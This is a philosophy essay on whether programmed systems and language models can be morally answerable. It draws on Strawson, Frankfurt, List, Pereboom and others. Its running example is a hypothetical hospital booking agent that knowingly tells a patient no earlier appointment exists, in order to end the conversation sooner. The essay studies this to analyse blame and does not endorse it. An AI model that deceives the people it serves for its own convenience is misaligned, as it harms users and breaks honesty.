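# Can a programmed system be morally answerable for what it does, and what would criticising it achieve?

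## What it means to be answerable for conduct

To be morally responsible for something is to be related to it in a way that makes praise, blame or a request for reasons appropriate. Philosophers have mostly studied this relation in adult humans, and for a long time they did so as part of the dispute about free will. Booking systems, chatbots and software agents are new candidates for moral responsibility. They give people information, turn down their requests and make arrangements for them, and some of what they do would be morally wrong if a clerk did it. The people affected can complain to whoever runs the system, but it is much less clear whether it makes sense to reproach the system itself, as they might reproach a clerk.

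People doubt that a programmed system can be morally answerable for its conduct for several reasons. Its design and inputs determine what it does, and somebody built it. Nobody has shown that it feels anything, and it may be unable to explain accurately why it did something. How much these reasons matter depends on what responsibility is and what a critic is trying to do, and people use the words "responsible" and "criticise" to mean several different things.

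### Causing harm, being faulty, being liable

Something can cause harm without doing wrong. Semler (2025) illustrates this in *On Artificial Moral Agency* with ice on a pavement that causes a pedestrian to fall and hurt their back. The ice did nothing wrong, because nobody can expect ice to meet a moral standard. People can sometimes be mere causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. They clearly caused it, but it is doubtful that they are to blame if they had no reason to expect anything like that to happen.

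Semler seems right that when people say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean that it is failing to perform its function, not that it is committing a moral wrong. Function and morality can even conflict, since software written to cheat pensioners is working properly when it cheats them.

Legal liability depends on the rules of a particular legal system. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even when nobody at the firm was careless, while a man who mocks a grieving friend has behaved badly but owes no damages. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, accepts that legal punishment may have extra conditions, but takes these to belong to the separate notion of legal responsibility.

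The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for radiation treatment, shows that causing harm and being faulty are different from being morally responsible. Over two years in the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The machine was a cause of harm, and it was faulty, since its software contained errors. Moral responsibility was harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists several factors besides the software, including inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, and they did not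 treat the machine as a candidate for blame.

According to the same entry, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have had some influence on what happened, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and been free to choose, which is the condition philosophers argue about most.

Someone can escape blame by having either an excuse or an exemption. A driver who could not have known that the brakes would fail has an excuse, so other people cannot blame the driver for this but can still blame them for other things. A small child has an exemption, which means that nobody can reasonably demand better conduct of the child. The philosopher Gary Watson introduced these terms to develop P. F. Strawson's contrast between dealing with someone as a party to a relationship and treating them as something to manage. People often offer both defences for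 a machine, although something exempt does not need an excuse. For example, "it was working from an out-of-date calendar" is an excuse, while "it is only a computer" claims an exemption.

### Three senses of moral responsibility

Philosophers also disagree about whether moral responsibility is one thing or several. An example of David Shoemaker's, which Smith discusses, helps introduce the dispute. George and Martha have been married for some years. Before each anniversary Martha hints at the present she would like, and each year George misses the hints and brings home carnations, the flowers she likes least. Eventually she stops hinting and stops looking forward to the day.

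The carnations may show that George is an inattentive husband. This is attributability, the sense of responsibility in which conduct reveals something good or bad about the one who acted. Martha may also have the right to ask him why he buys carnations every year, and to expect reasons she can assess. This is answerability, in which others can properly ask the one who acted to justify the conduct with reasons. And she may have the right to resent what he did, or to insist that he make up for it. This is accountability, in which others can properly hold the one who acted to a demand, through resentment, sanction or a claim for redress.

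Shoemaker thinks George is answerable for the carnations but not accountable for them. Martha is disappointed in him, but she keeps it to herself and feels no resentment. In a companion case, she finds proof that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she is then holding him accountable, because the affairs break a demand that defines the marriage, whereas the carnations only disappoint a hope she had for it.

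These distinctions grew out of an exchange between Watson and Susan Wolf in the 1990s. Wolf objected to theories on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their real values. She argued that a person may have those values because of a traumatic childhood, in which case the theory delivers only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson replied that conduct expressing a person's values reveals something important about them, whatever its history. He called this attributability, and granted that holding someone to a demand is a further step. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005) summarises the position as holding that a person is accountable when others can fairly sanction them. Fairness may require more than self-expression, such as a decent chance to have learned respect for the standard.

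T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith resist the division. For Scanlon, conduct that reflects a person's own judgments about reasons is enough to hold them fully responsible. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, objected that this treats attributability and answerability as the same thing and neglects accountability. Smith replied in a 2012 paper with the same main title, defending answerability as the only kind of moral responsibility.

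In her argument about accountability, Smith changes the story slightly so that Martha finally loses patience and tells George, with evident resentment, that she does not like carnations. George is the same man doing the same thing, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired a new sort of responsibility. The affairs are a worse failure than the flowers, and Smith thinks this is enough to explain why they deserve a stronger reaction.

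The argument about attributability is less decisive. Shoemaker gives the example of a mother who still cares about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He holds that her care reflects on her as a person, even though there is no point in asking her to justify it. Smith suspects that her care does rest on reasons to do with their shared history, since a mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it. She admits that such examples cannot settle the matter. Her better point is that Shoemaker's test counts too much as reflecting on the person. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person with it does, but nobody calls that person a coward for staying indoors out of fear of contamination.

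Smith seems to be right about George. But George has all the capacities in question, and the distinctions matter more for beings who have only some of them. Shoemaker discusses such cases in *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviews under the same title. The book divides quality of will (the good will, ill will or indifference that conduct expresses) into quality of character, of judgment and of regard for others. Attributability concerns character and goes with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns judgment and goes with approval or disapproval, and accountability concerns regard and goes with gratitude or anger. On this scheme, a psychopath can merit disdain for cruelty and still escape disapproval of his judgment, to the degree that he has serious difficulty seeing other people's interests as reasons. For some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, criticism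 of their judgment may be out of place, but it is still appropriate to demand that they feel what they have done.

Talbert doubts that the categories are so distinct, since people who call someone cruel are usually disapproving, in part, of how that person judges. That doubt is fair, but a being might still have one of these capacities and lack another, which is the possibility relevant to machines.

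### Fault reports, evaluations and moral criticism

Moral criticism means telling a target that its conduct was morally wrong, or showed a moral fault, in a way that calls for a response. A fault report such as "The booking page shows the wrong dates" is meant for whoever can fix the page, and it doesn't call for a response from the page itself.

Evaluating someone is also different from holding them answerable. One can grade a footballer as slow or a singer as flat without asking anything of them. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "dispraise". He thought that blame was only dispraise of someone whom a motive could have swayed, and that it should be as dispassionate as dispraise of a nose. Many philosophers think he left out the main feature of blame. In *Control, Responsibility, and Moral Assessment*, Smith (2008) follows Scanlon in holding that an adverse moral judgment, unlike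 an unwelcome description, includes a demand that its target justify or explain the conduct, or admit the fault.

Such a demand makes sense only if the person can answer it. Smith imagines that a hypnotist has made a man think "Jones is evil" whenever the telephone rings, although Jones is the man's best friend. It is a bad thought to have, but asking him to defend it would be senseless, because it baffles him as much as anyone else.

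The size of the harm does not make a criticism moral either. An engineer's miscalculation can kill hundreds of people and still be a non-moral failing. Taking one item too many through the express checkout is a trivial moral failing, because it breaks an obligation to the other people in the queue. Smith also distinguishes whether someone is open to criticism from who may voice it. Someone who shares a fault may be in no position to reproach another person for it, but the other person is no less responsible.

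### Acting wrongly and being responsible for it

The definition of moral criticism mentions wrong conduct as well as moral fault because one can arguably occur without the other. Semler distinguishes two types of moral agent on this basis. A deontic moral agent ("deontic" means having to do with duty) is an entity whose acts can be morally wrong. A responsible moral agent can also be accountable for those acts. A deontic agent must be able to act intentionally and have some grasp of moral concepts. A responsible agent must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

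Semler's plainest example is Suzie, a child who punches a classmate. People sincerely say that the punch was wrong, but they do not regard Suzie as morally responsible in the way an adult would be. Another example is Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment. He kills animals and eventually a woman without meaning to, and he knows to some extent that he has done wrong.

Semler argues that calling the punch "wrong" is not just a way of teaching Suzie, because people make the same judgment when she is not there to learn from it, and about adults whom no teaching will help. That seems a good argument. Another possibility is that Suzie is simply less responsible. Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees, but insists that whether something's acts can be assessed at all does not. This may be too sharp a distinction, since Semler grants that the underlying capacities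 come in degrees and that the boundary is vague, and a child presumably crosses it over some years.

Semler also uses the example of Kanav, who steals a coworker's dog because somebody has coerced him. Kanav does wrong but is not responsible for it, and Semler infers that there could be agents who are never responsible for the wrong they do. This argument is weaker than the one about the child because Kanav is an ordinary adult with an excuse. A critic can say that his act counts as wrong only because he is the sort of being who is normally responsible. Semler replies that it would be odd if the ability to do wrong depended on the more sophisticated capacity for responsibility, even on occasions when nobody exercises that capacity.

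Semler uses "responsible" to mean accountable, and allows that attributability or answerability might apply to merely deontic agents. On that view, a machine could do wrong, and could perhaps be asked for its reasons, without being a proper target of resentment or claims for redress.

### How programs and language models produce behaviour

A conventional program consists of written rules. It produces the same output whenever it has the same input and stored data, and a programmer who reads the code can usually find the line that accounts for that output. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes the typical industrial robot as following a complete script, with minimal sensing and no learning. Such rules reflect the purposes of the people behind them. An automatic content filter, for example, blocks what its developers, their managers and their clients thought users should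 not see.

A language model, by contrast, is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these weights. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them little by little so that the model becomes better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Further training then favours the kinds of answer the developer wants.

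When a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, while the text it receives varies. This text includes standing instructions from the organisation that deploys the model, the conversation so far and often the results of a database search. The model uses it to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete, so the same question can receive different answers. Some systems also act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a person configures and prompts an AI agent, the agent plans, breaks its goal into smaller ones and uses software tools, and the person then inspects the result.

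People wrote the training procedure, selected the text and composed the instructions, but nobody wrote a rule for what to tell a patient who wants an earlier appointment. An instruction such as "be honest with patients" is more text that shifts the probabilities of different replies, not a line of code that the system executes. Müller similarly observes that the programmer of a learning system does not really know which patterns in the data it has used. So "programmed" describes a language model only loosely. Its reply still has causes, though, and given the weights, the text and the outcome of the random draws, it could not have been different.

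### One false message, three systems

Suppose a patient with a painful hip has an appointment in eleven weeks and asks a hospital's booking system whether there is an earlier one. A cancellation has freed ten o'clock next Thursday, but the system replies that no earlier appointment exists, and she waits the eleven weeks. Three quite different systems could have produced that reply.

A fixed program applies written rules and cannot consider anything they leave out. For example, a patient asks a hospital's booking program for an earlier appointment. The hospital keeps cancelled appointments on a separate list for two days in case a ward needs them, but the program searches only the main list. It finds nothing before her current date and displays the standard message. If she types that the pain now keeps her awake at night, the message stays the same, because no rule mentions pain.

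Another is a reasons-responsive machine, a system whose behaviour changes in the right way when the reasons for and against an act change. Baum and colleagues' test is whether a system tracks reasons, meaning that its behaviour would be different if the reasons were different. This machine searches both lists and takes account of what the patient writes. It would have offered her Thursday if she had described symptoms that needed urgent attention, or if the hospital had released the appointment. Holding the appointment for a more urgent case may be defensible, but the false statement is not, since "there is one, but we are holding it for emergencies" would have served the same purpose. The machine responds to many reasons, but here it fails to respond to the reason against misleading her.

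The last is a rational agent, which treats considerations as reasons, is committed to standards and can correct itself by them. It knows about the Thursday appointment, regards the hospital's policy as a reason not to offer it, and accepts that it owes patients the truth. It still tells the patient there is nothing earlier, because that will end the conversation sooner. When she finds out and objects, it can recognise that it fell short of a standard it accepts, take the statement back, and be honest with the next patient for that reason.

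The patient sees only the message, so she cannot tell whether it came from a fixed program, a reasons-responsive machine or a rational agent, yet the fitting complaint seems to depend on which it was. If it was a fixed program, she would naturally report a fault or criticise the hospital for a rule that misleads people. If it was a rational agent, "You lied to me" seems as apt as it would be for a clerk. It is far from obvious what she should say to a reasons-responsive machine. The hospital is open to criticism in every case. Baum and colleagues argue that people who set an AI agent to work are answerable for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand.

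The three kinds are ideal types, and real systems may mix them. A hospital might put a language model in front of an old rule-based database, so that the system converses flexibly but its search ignores everything the patient has said. A system may respond well to reasons about urgency but not at all to reasons about honesty. The way a system is built does not settle which kind it is. A large enough body of written rules might cover a wide range of reasons, and a trained model might be rigid on a point nobody thought to test. Deciding which of the three a present AI system most resembles requires evidence about that system.

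## Whether conduct fixed by design and inputs can be criticised

People who think it makes no sense to reproach the hospital's booking system often have an argument like this in mind:

1. What the system tells the patient follows from its design and its inputs.
2. The system chose neither its design nor its inputs.
3. Nothing is answerable for what follows from things it did not choose.
4. So the system is not answerable for what it tells the patient.

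The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is hard to dispute, as long as a language model's inputs include the random draws that help select its words. The second is not quite right, because an AI agent may choose some of its own inputs, for example by deciding which records to look up or by writing notes that it reads later. But an earlier state of the agent explains those choices, and somebody else supplied its original design and first inputs. A defender of the argument can therefore restate the second premise to be about that starting point.

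The third premise applies to people as well as machines. Suppose a clerk tells the patient the same falsehood because he wants to go to lunch. He did not choose his genes, his upbringing or when she rang. If his conduct follows from things like these, the premise excuses him too. "Answerable" could also mean morally responsible in any of the three senses introduced earlier, and the premise is much more plausible for some than for others.

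### The same argument about people

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994), P. F. Strawson's son, defends a general version that he calls the Basic Argument. He argues that what people do when they act for a reason depends on what they are like mentally, including what they want and value. To be truly responsible for the action, they would have to be truly responsible for being like that, at least in some respects. For this they must have consciously and successfully chosen to be like that. But nobody can make such a choice without already having preferences or values to choose by. They would have to be responsible for those as well, so they must have chosen them using still earlier ones, and so on. Since nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything they do.

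Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. Perhaps the clerk used to be patient with callers and trained himself to be brisk. But he decided to do so because of what he was already like, and how far he succeeded depended on that too.

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain what he means by "truly" responsible. True responsibility is the kind that would make it at least intelligible that eternal torment could be a just punishment for what someone did. Strawson thinks most people believe they have this kind of responsibility, whether or not they believe in hell. If he is right that nobody has it, then punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

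Unlike the Basic Argument, the consequence argument depends on determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at any moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, states the consequence argument using the idea of an "untouchable" fact, one that no human being can, or ever could, do anything about, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. It is an untouchable fact that there were once dinosaurs, but not that a safe is locked, because someone might guess the combination.

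Van Inwagen then proposes a principle. If *p* is an untouchable fact, and it is also an untouchable fact that if *p* then *q*, then *q* is an untouchable fact. Let *p* be a complete description of the world ten million years ago, and let *q* be the fact that the clerk lies to the patient. The argument then runs as follows:

- Nobody can do anything about *p*, because it was settled before there were any people.
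- If determinism is true, the laws of nature guarantee that if *p* then *q*, and nobody can do anything about the laws of nature.
- So nobody, including the clerk, can do anything about *q*.

Van Inwagen doesn't conclude that people lack free will. He thinks it would be a mystery if the principle were false, but he also finds it mysterious how an undetermined choice could be up to anyone.

People can change a program's code, and the hospital could have had the program search both lists of appointments. Even if the program could do nothing about its own code, this does not help the hospital, which would need an argument that excuses everyone, not just the program.

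Anyone who wants to excuse the machine but not the clerk has to point to a difference between them. The clerk has feelings, for example, and understands what a lie is. These may be good reasons to treat him differently, but they belong to other arguments. The fact that design and inputs determine a system's conduct provides the difference only if human conduct is free of such causes in a way that makes people more responsible.

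One way to resist the Basic Argument is to question whether responsibility requires people to have made themselves. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports this requirement and partly contradicts it. That seems right. Most people are uneasy about blaming someone for a bad start in life, yet they blame a cruel man without first finding out how he became cruel.

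Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. They typically say that people are responsible for an action unless it came from certain kinds of constraint, such as a threat, a compulsion or a hypnotist's command. Strawson replies that this falls short of true responsibility. Many compatibilists agree, but do not think anyone needs the kind of responsibility that could justify reward in heaven or punishment in hell. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of responsibility matters.

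### Whether responsibility requires alternatives

The third premise is appealing partly because it seems that a determined system could not have done anything else. Many philosophers used to accept that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that this principle is false.

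He begins with Jones, who has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his own decision, he is not responsible for the act. If he takes the threat seriously but acts entirely on his earlier decision, he seems as responsible as he would have been without the threat. A critic can object that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

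Frankfurt designed his main example to avoid this objection. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere. He watches Jones and will step in only if Jones is about to decide on something else, using hypnosis or manipulating Jones's brain to make him decide as Black wishes. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, but he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt adds that a programmed machine could take Black's place.

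Suppose, similarly, that the hospital's booking system is a rational agent, and that the hospital has installed a filter that replaces any mention of a cancelled appointment with the standard denial. The agent writes the denial itself to end the conversation, so the filter never operates. The patient would have received the same message whatever the agent decided, but the agent is no less open to criticism, because the filter is not why the agent wrote the denial.

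This shows that a lack of alternatives does not by itself excuse an action. Determinism could still rule out responsibility, since the causes that determine an action, unlike Black, help to produce it. Frankfurt considers a revised principle on which people are not responsible for something if they did it because they could not have done otherwise. Anyone who thinks that determinism rules out responsibility could use this principle to excuse every determined action. Frankfurt rejects it because he thinks others accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse only because they take it to mean that the person did not really want to do it. He therefore prefers to say that people are not responsible if they did something *only* because they could not have done otherwise, and not because they really wanted to. This seems to fit ordinary excuses better, but it doesn't answer the Basic Argument,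 which rests on the claim that people did not choose what they really want.

### Alternatives at the level of agency

Christian List, a philosopher who works on free will and decision theory, thinks that free will does require alternatives, but that a system running deterministic code can have them. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
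- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant state it would not have performed the action, and with that state in similar circumstances it would have performed it again.

List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour includes them. He argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals already assumes a choice. For example, political scientists who explain why someone voted for one party assume that the voter compared the parties in some way and could have voted for another. If the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour has the same form, he thinks there is good reason to regard the system as having options.

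It is hard to see how a programmed system can have options if its code allows only one next step. List answers that whether it has options depends on the level of description. A complete low-level description of a medical booking system would give every weight and every processor operation, and would leave only one possible reply to a patient. A description at the level of agency might say that the system believes the Thursday appointment is being held for an emergency, wants to keep it free and is deciding how to answer the patient. Many low-level states fit this description, and some may lead to a false denial that the appointment is free while others lead to an honest explanation. Both replies are therefore possible at the level of agency. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List compares people who look for free will in physics to someone who denies that unemployment exists because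 quantum mechanics does not mention it.

Not every program qualifies. A chess computer can be described as choosing the move that best serves its goals, or as a rule that takes each position to the next one. List thinks the second description explains the computer equally well, so there is no need to credit it with free will. The booking program that searches only the main list would fail for the same reason. A more complex system might qualify if explaining it without beliefs and goals is practically infeasible. But it seems a little odd for feasibility to matter so much. Engineers may learn to explain a complex system in lower-level terms, and this would not seem to take away any of its abilities.

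Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, raises a more serious problem. List's formal account counts an action as possible for an agent if it is consistent with the agent's past attitudes and actions, even if the physical past rules it out. Birch points out that this definition assumes compatibilism, so it cannot be used to argue for compatibilism. He then rebuilds the consequence argument on the assumption that agents cannot do what is physically impossible. The agent cannot change the physical past, the laws of nature or the way physical states give rise to states of agency, and together these settle what the agent does.

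List can reject Birch's assumption, and Birch acknowledges that some compatibilists would. But the dispute then returns to whether the physical past limits what an agent can do in the sense that matters for responsibility. The distinction between levels gives "could have done otherwise" a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that this is the meaning a critic needs.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List conflates functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without people intervening as the system works, with the free will that responsibility requires. According to the paper, strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. It adds that if every sufficiently complex system counts as free, developers will be able to say that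 the system made the decision and they did not.

The objection is partly unfair to List. He says that his three conditions are not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. He thinks many animals have free will in his sense but are not morally responsible. A developer also would not escape criticism just because its system met his conditions, since two parties can be responsible for the same thing. Still, the warning is reasonable, because "free will" usually suggests more than List means by it, and a company's lawyers would not take care to explain the difference.

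### Randomness and unpredictability

Language models usually choose their words partly by random draws. If determination seems to rule out responsibility, this randomness might seem to restore it.

Van Inwagen gives a good example of why indeterminism does not help. Jane is deciding whether to confess a lie to John. Suppose a pulse of current in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left she will confess, if it goes right she will keep quiet, and nothing determines which way it will go. It is hard to see how the outcome could be up to Jane. If she made the pulse go left, its direction would no longer be undetermined.

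In another of his examples, quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, Alice's decision whether to lie is replayed 1,001 times from exactly the same starting point. She tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Anyone watching would come to think that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.

People can't run this experiment on Alice, but they can run a similar one on a language model by giving it the same text a thousand times. Suppose that in 300 of the replies it falsely tells the patient that there is no earlier appointment. Chance explains why she received one of those 300, and it would be strange to criticise the system for that. But the model's tendency to give the false reply so often comes from its weights and the text it received, and that tendency is a more sensible thing to criticise. An operator can usually switch off the randomness, so that the model always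 picks the most probable next piece of text. It is hard to believe that this would excuse the system, or that switching the randomness back on would make it responsible.

Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that randomness can make a person less responsive to reasons. Someone may correctly see good reason to choose A and not B, but if these reasons do not determine the choice, they may choose B anyway. A one-in-a-million chance of this would hardly matter, but any effect it had would be bad. The argument is weaker when the reasons are evenly balanced. A booking system that picks at random between two equally convenient appointments does no harm, though the random choice does not make it more responsible either.

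Kokko also thinks that List's theory may combine the disadvantages of determinism and chance. Only one outcome would be physically possible, but at the level of agency the choice might not follow from the agent's reasons. Kokko suggests that List could avoid the second problem by letting the agent's reasons determine the choice and finding the openness that freedom needs elsewhere in the agent's psychology.

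Unpredictability differs from randomness, because a fully determined system can be too complicated to predict, but unpredictability does not make a system responsible either. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know what he likes, but the choice is still his. Similarly, a very honest clerk's colleagues can predict that he will tell patients the truth, but that is no reason to give him less credit for it.

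### What is left without desert

Some philosophers accept much of the argument against responsibility and apply it to everyone. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom deny that people ever have basic desert. To deserve blame in this sense is to deserve it simply for what one did, whatever good or harm the blame would do. If the clerk deserved blame in this sense, he would deserve to suffer some resentment for his lie even if the resentment did not benefit him, the patient or anyone else.

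Pereboom's best-known argument for this denial compares ordinary determined actions with actions that neuroscientists have produced by manipulating someone's brain. That argument bears more directly on whether having a designer matters. *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (Pereboom 2017) also gives reasons for doubting desert that are unrelated to free will. One is that basic desert seems to treat harm to a wrongdoer as good in itself, which Pereboom finds dubious.

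Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas, who both defend responsibility, would keep the practice of giving people what they deserve because the practice as a whole has good effects. Pereboom suspects that "deserved" blame would then be only an incentive. He has a point, but the reason for applying a rule can differ from the reason for having it. A referee gives a penalty because a player committed a foul, even if the rule exists to improve the game.

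Pereboom would still have people criticise one another. He describes blame as a moral protest against what someone did, which aims to protect people from further wrongs, reconcile the wrongdoer with those affected, and improve the wrongdoer's character. The patient could still tell the clerk that he should not have lied to her, ask him why he did it and insist that he stop. She would only have to give up the idea that he deserves to suffer for it. *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* describes Pereboom's view as a form of answerability, which requires responsiveness to reasons but not free will.

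The third premise of the original argument therefore has to be assessed separately for each sense of responsibility. It is false for attributability. Caruso and Pereboom discuss Albert Einstein, who thought that forces beyond his control had determined his career and that he could claim no credit for it. Even if he was right, he was still an exceptionally original thinker. Similarly, a man's cruelty can reflect badly on him although he did not choose to become cruel.

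The premise also seems false for answerability. When the patient asks the clerk why he told her there was no earlier appointment, she wants to know what he thought justified it. "I wanted my lunch" answers her question, and she can tell him that it was a bad reason without first finding out whether he chose to be someone who puts lunch before honesty.

If accountability means that someone basically deserves resentment or punishment, the premise may well be true, and Caruso and Pereboom reject accountability as philosophers usually define it. But accountability also includes claims for redress, and some of these do not depend on desert. Caruso and Pereboom accept that a person can owe compensation because the people harmed have rights, even if that person does not deserve to suffer. They can also accept some penalties to deter wrongdoing, as long as these are not too severe.

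So the argument from determination threatens basic desert, for the clerk as much as for the machine. If the clerk can deserve blame although he did not choose what he is like, then a machine's not choosing its design does not show that it can't deserve blame. There may be other reasons why it can't. The program that searches only the main list is not answerable for its message, whether or not part of its code runs at random, because it has no view about what justifies the message and cannot take account of an objection.

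## Whether having a designer makes the difference

Somebody built the booking system to do certain things, whereas nobody arranged the many influences on the clerk to produce someone who would mislead patients. This difference may excuse the system but not the clerk. Parents and teachers also shape people on purpose, but they have much less control over the result than an engineer can have over a machine. People tend to think that victims of secret manipulation are less to blame for what they do. If designing a machine is like manipulating a person, the machine may have an excuse that the clerk lacks.

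### Ernie's zygote

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a well-known case of a designed person, which Fischer discusses in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and the laws of nature, and works out that a zygote with a particular structure, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She makes the zygote, and thirty years later the man, Ernie, does as she predicted. He is mentally healthy, deliberates well, and acts because he judges the action to be best. Nobody coerces him, and if he has any values he cannot give up, they do not motivate this action.

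Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. If determinism is true, the origin of an ordinary zygote does not differ from the origin of Ernie's in any way that matters to whether the resulting person is free or responsible.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is free or morally responsible.

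Mele does not accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise. The argument also does not help someone who wants to excuse a designed machine and still blame the clerk. They need the first premise, since Ernie's origin has to excuse him, but they have to reject the second, or the clerk will have the same excuse if determinism is true.

### Professor Plum's four histories

Pereboom's four-case argument moves from manipulation to ordinary life by small steps. In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and in every case he meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He does not act out of character or from an irresistible desire. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, he would have decided differently if some of his reasons had been different, and he can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.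 Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the current version:

- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. In his present circumstances, this causes him to kill White.
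- **Case 3:** Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in the same way, when he was too young to do anything about it.
- **Case 4:** Plum had a normal upbringing, but determinism is true.

The argument moves from each case to the next on the premise that no difference between them can explain, in a principled way, why Plum would be responsible in one and not the other. Between Cases 1 and 2 the main change is the delay, and Pereboom thinks it cannot matter whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the crime. In Case 3 the cause is less strange, but Plum had no more control over it. In Case 4 determinism applies to everything, not just to the training that made Plum selfish. So if Plum is not responsible in Case 1, he is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom's explanation is that factors beyond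 Plum's control determine his decision in every case. He adds that it would make no difference if the manipulator were a machine that had come into existence by chance.

If the hospital's booking system is a rational agent, it most resembles Plum in Case 2. The clerk resembles Plum in Case 3 or 4. Anyone who wants to excuse only the system therefore has to find a difference that matters between Case 2 and the clerk's case.

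### Running the cases backwards

Compatibilists can resist the manipulation argument in two ways. A hard-line reply denies that manipulation of this kind excuses Plum. A soft-line reply accepts that it does, but looks for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, recommends the hard line in most cases, because an opponent can usually change the story slightly to remove whatever difference a soft-liner finds. To prevent this, the soft-liner would have to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free action, and McKenna sees no convincing reason to believe that.

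McKenna's own reply starts with Case 4. Plum has the emotional life of any normal adult, so he can feel remorse, resent an insult and be grateful for a kindness. Someone undecided about determinism should treat it as an open question whether he is responsible. Pereboom insists that the cases do not differ in any way that matters, so the question must also be open in Case 1. McKenna only has to cast enough doubt on the claim that the manipulated Plum is not responsible, rather than prove that he is.

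Pereboom answers that an undecided person should let clear cases settle unclear ones, and that Case 1 is clearer than Case 4. McKenna concedes that Case 1 carries some weight, but he thinks ordinary lives should count too. He describes a woman who, as a child, watched a parent endure brutal early chemotherapy and a slow death, and came to believe that nobody should squander their life. She did not choose the experience that gave her this value, but she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for how she lives by it.

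Fischer raises a similar objection to the zygote argument. Suppose that John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident, despite using contraception. This surely has no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for something he does thirty years later. It would also seem irrelevant if they had wanted a child, or even somehow intended him to perform that very action. And if their intentions are irrelevant, it is hard to see why Diana's should matter. Fischer concludes that the argument ends in a stalemate, because people will hold Ernie responsible if they begin with his parents but not if they begin with Diana, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

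Fischer seems right about this, but the stalemate is about whether determinism excuses everyone. Whether people start from the designed person or the ordinary person, they treat the two alike, so neither starting point supports excusing only the machine.

### Whose way of deciding it is

Some soft-line replies succeed only against Case 1. Buckareff argues that when neuroscientists intervene directly, Plum's decision is not even his intentional action. Buckareff compares Plum to someone whose intentions a neurophysiologist reads and chooses to match by producing the person's movements, so that what the body does is up to the neurophysiologist. This seems to fit an operator who steps in to rewrite a booking system's reply, but not a designer who finished work months ago.

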